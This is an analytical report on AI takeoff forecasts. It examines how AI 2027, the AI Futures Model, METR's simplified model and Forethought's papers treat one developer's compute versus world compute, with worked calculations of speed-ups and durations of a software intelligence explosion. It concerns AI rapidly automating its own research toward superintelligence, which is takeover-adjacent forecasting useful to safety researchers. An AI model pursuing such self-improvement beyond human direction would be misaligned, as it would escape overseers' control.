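AI 2027's takeoff happens inside OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the world in AI. Romeo Dean's compute forecast, an April 2025 supplement to the scenario, projects that the compute OpenBrain uses will grow very fast from year to year. But the takeoff forecast, a separate supplement from the same month by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, does not use those projections. It calculates a takeoff of about one year with compute held fixed.

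### The share Dean projected

Dean estimated the world's AI compute from the supply chain. Chip production depended mainly on two scarce inputs, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. He expected the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65x a year and their performance per unit area to grow 1.35x, which together give growth of about 2.25x a year. The world's stock would rise from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

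Dean then divided this total among the companies that would use it. OpenAI's reported costs implied that it had rented an average of 250,000 H100e during 2024, and Dean estimated that it had reached 460,000 by December, about 5% of the world total. He assumed for illustration that OpenAI would stay in the lead, and projected that its share would reach 15% to 20% by the end of 2027. That would be 15 million to 20 million H100e, roughly 40 times its December 2024 level. The world's stock grows by a factor of about ten over that period, and OpenAI's share by a factor of about four.

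The leader's share rises because its revenue lets it outbid smaller users of cloud compute. It also starts building its own data centres in late 2026 and acquires about 6% of the world's AI compute for some $90 billion. Its main rivals gain too, and Dean projects that the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta will rise from 21% of the world's AI compute to 65%. He warns that his "leading company" could be any of the top one to three developers.

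The first year of this forecast has held up well. Dean forecast that the leader would have 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million, from July 2025 to February 2026. The later estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million, which is also 9% of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by then. Sales are the fair comparison because Dean counted all chips produced, installed or not. OpenAI's share of chips in operation was probably higher, and Epoch AI puts it at 10% to 15%.

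Some of the agreement is luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. Dean put the world's stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million H100e, when it was probably six or seven million, and he expected it to double in 2025, when it roughly tripled. His next figure is a 14% share between April 2026 and March 2027, at the top of the 11% to 14% range that power forecasts imply for OpenAI at the end of 2026.

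### What the share does to training and experiments

The scenario's AI models run from Agent-0 to Agent-4. Multiplying Dean's world total by OpenBrain's share, and then by the fraction of its compute that goes to training, gives the compute behind each one:

| Model | Training period | World AI compute (W) | OpenBrain's share (s) | Fraction on training (a) | Compute on training | Fraction of world total |
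|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024–May 2025 | 10 million H100e | 6% | 40% | 0.24 million H100e | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025–Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 0.65 million | 3.6% |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026–Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 1.9 million | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 | Mar–Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 2.3 million | 3.8% |
| Agent-4 | Aug–Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 2.9 million | 3.6% |

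Davidson's framework tracks the quantity in the last column, the fraction of the world's compute that goes to the largest training run. (Dean's figures cover all of OpenBrain's training, so the largest run alone would be a little smaller.) This fraction stays between about 2% and 5% while OpenBrain's share of the world's compute triples, because OpenBrain also halves the proportion of its compute that it uses for training. The last column alone therefore shows little of the change in OpenBrain's position. Its training compute grows by a factor of 12, while the compute it has left for everything else grows by a factor of 32, from 0.36 million H100e to 11.5 million.

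Experiment compute grows far more. Dean estimated that OpenAI spent 4% of its compute on research experiments in 2024, or about 10,000 H100e. In the last quarter of 2027, OpenBrain spends 35% of 15 million H100e on them, or 5.25 million. That is 525 times as much:

| | 2024 | Late 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI compute (year end) | 8.5 million H100e | 100 million H100e | 12x |
| Developer's average use as a share of that total | 2.9% | 15% | 5x |
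| Fraction of its compute spent on experiments | 4% | 35% | 9x |
| Experiment compute | 10,000 H100e | 5.25 million H100e | 525x |

A modeller who used growth in world compute as a proxy for growth in experiment compute would therefore get 12x instead of 525x. Accounting for the developer's share would raise the figure to 60x, and the rest comes from decisions inside the developer.

The fivefold growth in the share is a little too high. The starting share divides OpenAI's average use during 2024 by the world's stock in December, after a year of rapid growth, which puts it below the 5% Dean gives for the end of that year. Dividing average use by the average world stock in each period gives about 4% for 2024 and 17% for late 2027. World growth, the rising share and reallocation then contribute factors of 14, 4 and 9, and the total is still 525.

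The ninefold reallocation is much less certain. Dean calls this part of his forecast a best guess, and its starting point may be far too low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more compute for research and experiments in 2024 than for final training runs, whereas Dean gives training ten times as much as experiments. The two may draw the line between training and experiments differently, and Dean counts the generation of synthetic training data separately. But if experiments took 30% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, they used 75,000 H100e, and their compute would grow 70-fold by late 2027.

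### How the takeoff forecast gets to one year

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures takeoff from March 2027, when OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in the scenario. This AI does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder and 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher on 5% of its compute. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same standard for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.

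The next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher there. The final milestone, artificial superintelligence, requires a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from the new AI. They assumed that the number of researchers and the hardware would stay fixed, and that nobody could train a model with more compute than the superhuman coder needed. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone. A speed-up of 5 means that one week with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it.

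| Step | Human-only time, median | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The speed-up rises during each step, and the forecast interpolates exponentially between the two values. If T is the human-only time, and the speed-up grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the work progresses, then

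calendar time = T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁).

This gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.30 years, for the second step and 0.16 years for the third. The first step comes to 0.40 years if the human-only time is exactly four years, and to about 0.34 after allowing for the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. All three agree closely with the published medians, so the human-only times and the speed-ups are enough to reproduce them without any figure for compute.

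The human-only times are mostly judgement. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered several reasons why a superhuman coder might fall short as a researcher. Teaching it the missing skills might take two years if the training needed no extra compute. If it did, the teaching might take about five years, because researchers would have to wait for better algorithms to bring the training within the fixed compute budget. A developer that could buy more chips would finish sooner.

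For the second step, AI 2027 assumes that each doubling of total research effort improves AI researchers by a constant factor. It estimates that automating a median researcher takes 10 years of work at the 2025 pace, and that reaching the superhuman researcher takes five more, an increase of 50%. The next gap is twice as large, so total effort must grow by 50% twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes roughly 19 more years at the 2025 pace. A similar calculation gives 95 years for the last step.

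The resulting median date for superintelligence is April 2028, just over a year after the superhuman coder. (In the scenario it arrives in December 2027, because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their forecasts after settling the story.) The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so "about one year" is the middle of a very wide range. The team also consulted professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who expected both of the steps they estimated to take longer, with medians of 0.55 years for the first and one year for the second.

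### Where OpenBrain's compute comes in

The milestone definitions refer to one company's compute, since the AI has to run on 5% of it, but the number of copies depends on the size of the company's staff. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, OpenBrain has 10 million H100 equivalents and could use 5% of them to run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher. They treat these copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best humans, which is about 30 agents for each of OpenBrain's human researchers.

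A developer with a third of the chips and the same staff would need an AI that took a third as much compute to run to reach the first milestone, so it would probably get there later. The length of takeoff would stay the same, because the forecast measures it from the day the company reaches the milestone, on whatever compute the company has.

OpenBrain's compute also appears in the definition of the speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare progress with AI to the progress OpenBrain would make without it, given the staff and compute that existing trends would provide. They use the same baseline for every company so that a firm can't raise its speed-up just by dismissing its human researchers. The definition makes clear that they had one leading developer in mind, but Dean's share is still not an input.

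The size of the speed-ups depends on how scarce compute is. A superhuman coder could write code perhaps 100 times faster than existing staff, but experiments would still take time to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore considered ways that faster coding could help a company get more out of its chips. The company could give nearly all its experiment compute to the most promising project for a while, which they think would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It could also run smaller experiments, waste fewer of them on bugs and test more variables at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied these gains, with a small deduction because all the AI coders would share the same blind spots. The result was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

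Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods of estimating the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher. The first, listing the separate gains as before, gave a speed-up of 417, which they rejected as too high. The second began with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on compute.

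If researchers think 30 times faster, each has a thirtieth of the compute per unit of thinking time. AI 2027 calculates that the researchers would therefore keep 22% of the thirtyfold gain, for a speed-up of about 7 times, though its formula gives 26%, or nearly 8 times. Adding more copies, raising everyone to the level of the best researcher and allowing for lost diversity brings the total speed-up to 26 times.

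The third method used an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated how much faster progress would be if their company had 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged a speedup of about 5 times, which two adjustments raised to 24. But they were asked to assume that compute for training and experiments would keep growing at its recent rate. Their answers may therefore reflect some of that growth, even though the forecast that uses them is meant to hold compute fixed.

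Throughout, compute appears as a ratio, either a tenth of what researchers have now or a thirtieth per unit of thinking time. Poll respondents presumably had their own employer's chips in mind. Nobody multiplied the world total of 100 million H100e by a developer's share of 15% or 20%. If Dean had projected a 5% share for 2027, the published takeoff would still be about one year unless Kokotajlo and Lifland had also changed their judgement of the speed-ups or the human-only times.

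The influence between the two documents is stronger in the other direction. Dean says his projections of how OpenBrain uses its compute depend heavily on the scenario's rapid progress. He gives experiments a growing share of that compute because, in the scenario, AI has made research labour abundant and experiment compute has become the bottleneck. The 35% for late 2027 is therefore partly a result of the takeoff, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

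Combining the two documents would also contradict the assumption that compute stays fixed. In Dean's figures, OpenBrain's experiment compute rises 5.4-fold during 2027, from about 1 million H100e in the first quarter to 5.25 million in the last. The firm's total compute grows 2.1-fold, almost entirely because the world's stock grows, and the fraction used for experiments grows 2.5-fold. Most of the rise in OpenBrain's share of the world's compute comes earlier and affects how much compute it has when takeoff begins.

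Kokotajlo and Lifland list growth in training and experiment compute among the things they had no time to model. Including it would shorten their takeoff. If ten times less compute cuts research speed to 40% of its original level, and the same relation holds in reverse, 5.4 times more compute would nearly double the speed by the end of 2027. Researchers in their informal Twitter poll expected less from extra compute. The median answer was that ten times more would make research somewhere between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, which implies a gain of 14% to 66% from 5.4 times more. But they were thinking of human researchers, and a company with tens of thousands of fast AI researchers would probably have more use for extra chips.

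### The compute series in the AI Futures Model

By December 2025 the AI 2027 team, now publishing as the AI Futures Project, had replaced both its timelines model and its takeoff model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model's equations include the compute and human workforce of the leading AI project. It is the clearest case so far of a takeoff model that calculates with one developer's compute.

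In the published account, the model takes a single series for the leading project's compute, which corresponds to W × s, rather than separate inputs for world compute and the developer's share. It divides that compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders. Experiment compute therefore grows only as fast as the project's total, which rules out a reallocation like Dean's ninefold one.

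The milestone for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks does refer to a larger stock of chips. It requires that, with half of the United States' AI compute, the AI could do any tenth of the remote jobs it can automate. The AI Futures Project calculates its milestones for general capabilities only roughly, and they don't affect the pace of AI research in the model.

The compute series is fixed in advance, so AI progress in the model cannot lead to better chip designs, faster chip production or a richer economy that buys more chips. The series also grows more slowly than the leader's compute in AI 2027, which Dean projected would rise 3.4x a year.

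METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published an approximation of the later years. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. In it, Thomas Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, and that growth then falls steadily from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058. He describes the figures after 2030 as close to those in the AI Futures Model.

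If the leading project's compute doubles every year, the project could be keeping a constant share of a world stock that also doubles, or gaining a rising share of a stock that grows more slowly. Dean thought that a limited supply of silicon wafers would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year after 2027. With chips still improving by 1.35x a year, the world's stock would eventually grow about 1.7x a year, and a project that doubled its compute annually would raise its share by nearly a fifth each year. OpenAI's share has recently grown faster, by about a third a year, but that rate could not continue far into the 2030s.

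Takeoff in the new model begins much later than in AI 2027. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031. The comparable version of the old timelines model gave January 2027, five years earlier. About one year of the delay comes from slower growth in the leading project's compute and workforce. Another year comes from including experiment compute, which the old model left out. The remaining three come from new estimates of other inputs and from a smaller role for AI assistance before coding is fully automated.

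### How compute affects the new takeoff

In the AI Futures Model, research effort is the number of experiments a project can run multiplied by its research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The number of experiments depends on coding labour and experiment compute. Each can partly make up for a shortage of the other, but both have diminishing returns. Research effort makes software more efficient. Greater efficiency and more training compute for the leading project both raise effective compute, which makes the AI a better coder with better research taste.

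Once coding is automated, extra coders help less and less, because the project doesn't have enough compute to run all their experiments. The fastest takeoffs therefore depend on taste. The AI Futures Project tests whether taste could drive an accelerating takeoff by itself, with no increase in compute and no further progress in coding. Suppose taste improves in proportion to S^m, where S is software efficiency, while each further improvement in software becomes harder in proportion to S^β. Then each doubling of research speed takes

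b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Lifland's median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the old takeoff forecast the corresponding figure was about 0.7, so doublings came faster and faster.

The amount of compute doesn't appear in this formula. A project with 5% of the world's chips and one with 50% would have the same b, although the larger one could run more experiments and so progress faster at every stage. The pattern of acceleration depends on how quickly AI taste improves. The AI Futures Project estimated that rate from how fast past AI systems moved through the range of human performance on various tasks, and it attributes most of the change from the old forecast to this estimate.

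The values of m and β are very uncertain. In 38% of the simulations, taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027. In the other 62%, progress driven by taste slows down, and growth in the leading project's compute matters much more.

By METR's approximation, the leading project's compute would roughly double over a one-year takeoff in the early 2030s. Over a takeoff lasting from the start of 2031 to the end of 2035, it would grow about 26-fold, which raises effective compute by the same factor even if software stops improving. Growing compute can therefore sustain a takeoff that would otherwise stall, but it adds little to one that is over in months. The AI Futures Project reports the same pattern. Compared with the old forecast, the new model makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely, and the group thinks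 growth in compute is the main reason very slow takeoffs became less likely.

METR's simplified model also gives compute a large role. Compute contributes more than labour to the growth of research output, because extra coders working in parallel add little. Kwa doesn't say whose compute he counts, but his series stands in for the leading project's compute, so it has to be one developer's. Because the model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, he offers it as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated and makes no claim about how long takeoff lasts after that.

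The published takeoff results use two starting points. The AI Futures Project gives a 38% chance that takeoff from the superhuman coder to superintelligence is as fast as AI 2027's median of about one year. A correction in January 2026 made the new model's takeoff slightly slower than first published. The group's main results start from a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, which can replace an AI project's whole coding staff but doesn't have to be as cheap to run. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of reaching superintelligence within one year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. The median run takes about five years.

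Lifland's own forecast is faster than the model's, raising the chance of a takeoff within a year to 30% and within three years to 60%. His main reason is that the model's compute series is fixed, while AI could improve chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He thinks a year might be long enough for this to make a substantial difference. The leading project would then have more compute than the model allows, which would matter most when software progress alone wasn't fast enough. He also expects AI projects with plentiful labour to move towards research that needs fewer chips, which would weaken the bottleneck on experiments.

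Kokotajlo agrees that takeoff would probably be faster than the model predicts, but he doubts the pattern in its simulations that early automation of coding tends to go with a fast takeoff. Among the runs that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more strongly than AI 2027's median, compared with 17% of all runs. He suspects that later automation could lead to an even faster takeoff, because developers would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then. The first AI systems to cross the threshold might also use that compute very inefficiently, which would leave plenty of room for software to improve.

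## Whose compute do Forethought's software intelligence explosion papers assume?

Forethought's papers describe research inside one AI developer, but their equations contain no figure for that developer's compute. The papers hold hardware fixed, as AI 2027's takeoff forecast does. Whose compute is counted matters mainly for estimating the inputs, because some of the evidence comes from the whole field of AI and some from single laboratories.

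### When progress speeds up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the basic argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from AI that can do all the work of AI research and development, which they call ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). A developer with enough compute to train such a system also has enough to run many copies of it. They estimate that the compute used to train a leading model today could run hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years.

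Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide research AI software, most of them far from the frontier. One developer's training compute could therefore supply more research labour than the whole field does now. The advantage would be smaller at first if early systems had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought.

Whether the extra labour leads to ever faster progress depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which an AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months,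 and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, though real software would reach physical limits first.

The return parameter r is the number of times software doubles each time the cumulative research input doubles. Each new doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

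2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 3, the time falls by 37% with each doubling. If r is 0.7, it grows by 35%, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year if the first doubling takes a month.

### How the authors estimate r

The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI compared growth in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in the field, and its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main training run, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. They lowered this range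 to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had growing amounts of compute for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reach a single median in several steps:

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
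| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Several of those adjustments are rough judgements, and the paper's range, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes both progress that soon slows and progress that accelerates very sharply. The paper gives progress about a 60% chance of accelerating at first.

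### How quick and how big

In this third paper, ASARA can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That multiplies the company's research labour by 900. The simulation starts when the company deploys ASARA, and it has three main inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
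| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A fourth, less important input is how much progress speeds up when the number of parallel researchers doubles. Its median is 0.3, so doubling the researchers speeds up progress by about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). Acceleration is therefore much gentler than in the toy model. At the medians, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the last.

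Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates of the initial speed-up. Answers from five AI company employees, which AI 2027 also used, imply a speed-up of 10 when the question was about the total effect, and 28 when it was about each source of improvement separately. AI 2027's poll on working with less compute implies 21, and its lists of separate gains give 5 for AI less capable than ASARA and 417 for AI more capable. Davidson and Houlden's own equations give 15, because 30 times as many researchers raise the pace 2.8-fold and thinking 30 times faster raises it 5.5-fold. They chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because earlier AI would already have found the easy improvements. Most of these estimates come from AI 2027 or share its respondents, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

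The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden assume that a developer trains ASARA with 10²⁸ FLOP, whereas a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. Software could therefore become perhaps 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning (four factors of ten, with a range of two to six). AI could also learn more efficiently than people do, for example through better-chosen data, freedom from the brain's physical constraints and direct communication between copies. They estimate that this adds 4 to 14 factors of ten, but trim the range to 4 to 10 because the high end seems extreme and some gains may overlap. When Davidson later raised the upper figure from 10 to 16, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose by about 10 percentage points, but the chance of fitting in three years hardly changed.

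Random draws from these ranges produce the headline results:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The authors round the one-year figures to 60% and 20% but have little confidence in the exact numbers. A "year of progress" includes progress from both software and compute. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one requires six years' worth of software progress. The results change by no more than two percentage points in a variant where the developer must also shorten its training runs as progress accelerates. From a rough comparison, the authors estimate about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast.

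The initial speed-up alone nearly reproduces both one-year figures. If software progress stayed at its initial pace, fitting three years' progress into one would need a speed-up of at least 6, and fitting in ten years' would need at least 20. The distribution for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of at least 6 and a 17% chance of at least 20. Progress may accelerate or slow down in individual runs, but these differences largely cancel out over a year. Acceleration matters more over four months, when a constant pace would give only a 21% chance of three years' progress, about half the published figure.

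### Why the model needs no amount of compute

Software progress in the model depends on AI research labour and compute for experiments. Labour rises in proportion to the level of software, S, so the equations reduce to

growth rate of S = constant × S^0.05 × C^0.3

with the authors' median values. C is experiment compute. As S approaches its limit, the model lowers r, and the exponent on S falls and becomes negative.

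Davidson and Houlden never give C a value. C stays fixed after ASARA arrives, and they set the combined effect of C and the constant by choosing the initial pace. They estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days. A modeller could set C to a developer's 2 million H100e or to the world's 20 million. The constant would differ, but the first doubling would still take about 11 days and the later results would be the same.

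The compute the developer uses for AI research must stay fixed. Fixing the world's hardware would not be enough, because the developer could still rent more chips or move chips from serving customers to research. In the general formula, this means W × s × a must stay constant, although none of the three factors appears in the model.

### Field-wide evidence for one developer's future

Epoch AI estimated r for the whole field by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of researchers. A firm with a constant fraction of those researchers would have the same r, however small the fraction. A leading laboratory that hired faster than the rest of the field would have a lower r if it relied only on its own research. If its research effort grew 20% faster than the field's, r would fall from the median of 1.2 to 1, and the acceleration would disappear. But such a laboratory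 also uses ideas from universities and rivals, so counting only its own staff leaves out some of the research behind its progress.

Past growth in compute raises the same problem, with potentially larger effects. In the model, labour and compute contribute equally to research. A modeller who credits all past progress to labour therefore overstates r by a factor of

1 + growth of compute / growth of labour,

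with both growth rates in doublings a year. Suppose the world's compute doubled three times for every doubling of researchers. Correcting for this would reduce r from 4 to 1. For a developer whose compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, it would reduce r to about 0.8.

Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller correction, from 4 to 3, because they think the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Those training runs have grown along with the available compute, so the number of such experiments has not increased. If they are right, most past growth in compute did not relieve the shortage of useful experiments. The estimate of r therefore depends more on whether a modeller counts chips or large experiments than on whether the chips belong to one developer or the world.

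The initial speed-up, by contrast, is for a single company. The survey respondents imagined their own company with more and faster staff, and ASARA is defined in terms of the researchers at one company. The respondents also assumed that compute would grow, which conflicts with the assumption of fixed hardware here, as it did in AI 2027.

Davidson and Houlden then multiply the field's pace by this one-company speed-up. To get their three-month doubling time, they start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months across the field, then shorten it to allow for other kinds of improvement. If only one developer has ASARA, the ideas it takes from others will keep arriving at the old pace. If half its progress comes from outside, an eightfold speed-up of its own research would make its total progress only 4.5 times as fast. Fitting three years of progress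 into one would then need an 11-fold speed-up of its own research, and at a constant pace the chance of that is 39% instead of 60%. The problem disappears if the respondents already allowed for outside ideas, or if all the leading developers automate at about the same time and share what they learn.

A specific amount of compute appears only in the estimate of the distance to the limits. The 10²⁸ FLOP for training ASARA is a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest laboratory could use by the end of the decade. In a footnote, the authors assume that the laboratory performs 10²¹ FLOP a second, both to train ASARA and to run it. That is the output of about a million H100s, less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If each AI researcher needed as much computation as a human brain, the laboratory could run a million of them, enough to replace each of 1,000 employees with 30 copies working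 at 30 times human speed.

This figure has little effect on the results. If a smaller developer trained ASARA with a tenth of the compute, its software would already be ten times closer to human efficiency, which would shorten the distance to the limits by one year of progress out of a median of 11.

### Could a shortage of compute stop it?

AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and with fixed hardware millions of them might have to wait for the same few chips. Davidson considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, and he answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard economic formula:

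speed of progress = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is compute and L is research labour, each measured relative to its present level, so the formula works in ratios too. The parameter ρ (rho) expresses how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, fixed compute puts a ceiling on the speed of progress, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they become:

| ρ | Speed with 900 times as much labour | Maximum speed with unlimited labour |
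|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |

Epoch AI had cited research on American manufacturing in which labour and capital substitute for each other about as poorly as in the row for ρ = −0.4. If AI research resembled manufacturing in this respect, progress could never reach six times its present speed. Davidson mentions other economic estimates of ρ that range from −1.2 to −0.15.

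Davidson doubts that any of these estimates apply. Economists typically see the ratio of labour to capital change by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their data cover increases in the number of workers, but not workers becoming much cleverer or faster. ρ also tends to be nearer zero over longer periods, perhaps because businesses find new ways to use whatever is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might make such changes to their own work in days or weeks.

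He also thinks the implied ceilings are implausibly low. A vast supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop them early and improve every part of the system, while a washing machine factory has few of these options. Some improvements, such as better ways of prompting a model or connecting it to tools, need little experimental compute. A sceptic has to believe that compute would limit progress by every one of these routes.

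On this basis, Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He says the difference within this range is small until AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution. But under the formula, with only 900 times as much labour, progress is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at −0.2. The third paper still uses ρ = 0, which Davidson thinks is probably a little too high. Its median initial speed-up of 8 allows for some bottleneck at the start, but the later stages have no such limit.

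Another of Davidson's replies depends on whose compute he counts. He argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative, such as those that use 1% of the laboratory's compute. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments "the world" could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithms kept improving.

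The continued improvement of algorithms is only weak evidence about what would happen if a developer ran short of compute, because large experiments may have become scarcer for the world as a whole but not for the developer making the progress. Suppose the largest run grows from 1% of the world's compute to 4%, while the developer's share grows from 2.5% to 10%. The number of runs of the largest size that the world could support at once falls from 100 to 25, but the developer can support 2.5 both before and after.

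Davidson later stated the objection for a single laboratory, dividing its total compute by the compute in its largest training run. He guessed that this ratio had fallen a little over the past decade, or perhaps stayed level, and accepted that this version strengthens the sceptic's case. Raw compute has grown by many orders of magnitude without either labour or compute becoming an absolute bottleneck, which is evidence against a strongly negative ρ. The number of large experiments per laboratory has changed far less, so history is a weaker test of what happens when labour suddenly becomes abundant.

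Overall, Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that is five years of progress. The estimate is broadly consistent with the later paper's 57% for three years of progress and 18% for ten, but the two papers are not independent because Davidson helped write both.

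### What if compute keeps growing?

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that holding compute fixed is conservative. Kokotajlo objected that compute would probably grow two- to fourfold a year during the explosion, and asked why they had left out such a large contributor to progress.

Davidson's first, cautious answer was that growth in compute already adds about half a year of progress each year, so a simulation's four years of progress in one year would become 4.5. But more compute also speeds up software research. If r were 0.5, each doubling of compute would eventually lead to one further doubling of software, and compute growth would add a full year of progress instead of half a year. If r were at least 1, three times as much compute might make the later part of the explosion two to three times as fast.

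He agreed that progress after full automation would be roughly proportional to compute, but he expected this to affect the speed of the explosion more than its eventual size. Ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve, but the total after a year might still be only about eleven years of progress, because progress slows quickly once r falls below 1. The effect on speed matters more for forecasting how soon AI reaches a given level, and the published simulations leave it out.

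Davidson also pointed to a variant in which compute grows while AI gradually takes over research during the five years before full automation. It gives a 59% chance of three years of progress in one year, and a 32% chance of ten years of progress in one year. The increase in the ten-year figure is not good evidence that growing compute speeds up progress, because the authors also changed other inputs to suit the earlier start. Davidson said that this variant would produce a slower takeoff if the inputs were unchanged. Compute is also meant to stop growing once ASARA arrives, although users can imitate later growth by choosing a higher threshold for full automation.

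Neither Kokotajlo nor Davidson specified whose compute would grow two- to fourfold. Both the world's stock, which recently tripled, and OpenAI's, which grew fourfold, fit that range. Over a single year the difference is modest, and a developer could also move chips from serving customers to research.

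## When does replacing the world total with one firm's share change a takeoff's length?

Replacing the world's AI compute with one developer's 15% share does not necessarily make a modelled takeoff six times as long, and may not lengthen it at all. The effect depends on how compute enters the model and on what evidence the modeller used to set the model's constants. The growth equations below come from published work, but the comparisons between world and firm and all the worked durations are this report's own calculations, not results the modellers reported.

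### A fixed training threshold

Some models start takeoff when the largest training run reaches one level of effective compute and end it when the run reaches a higher level. The effective compute in the run is W × s × a × A, where A is the efficiency of software. If s and a are constant, they don't affect how fast this product grows. The time between the two levels is

duration = log(gap) / log(compute growth × software growth),

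where the gap is the higher level divided by the lower one, and each growth figure is a yearly multiple.

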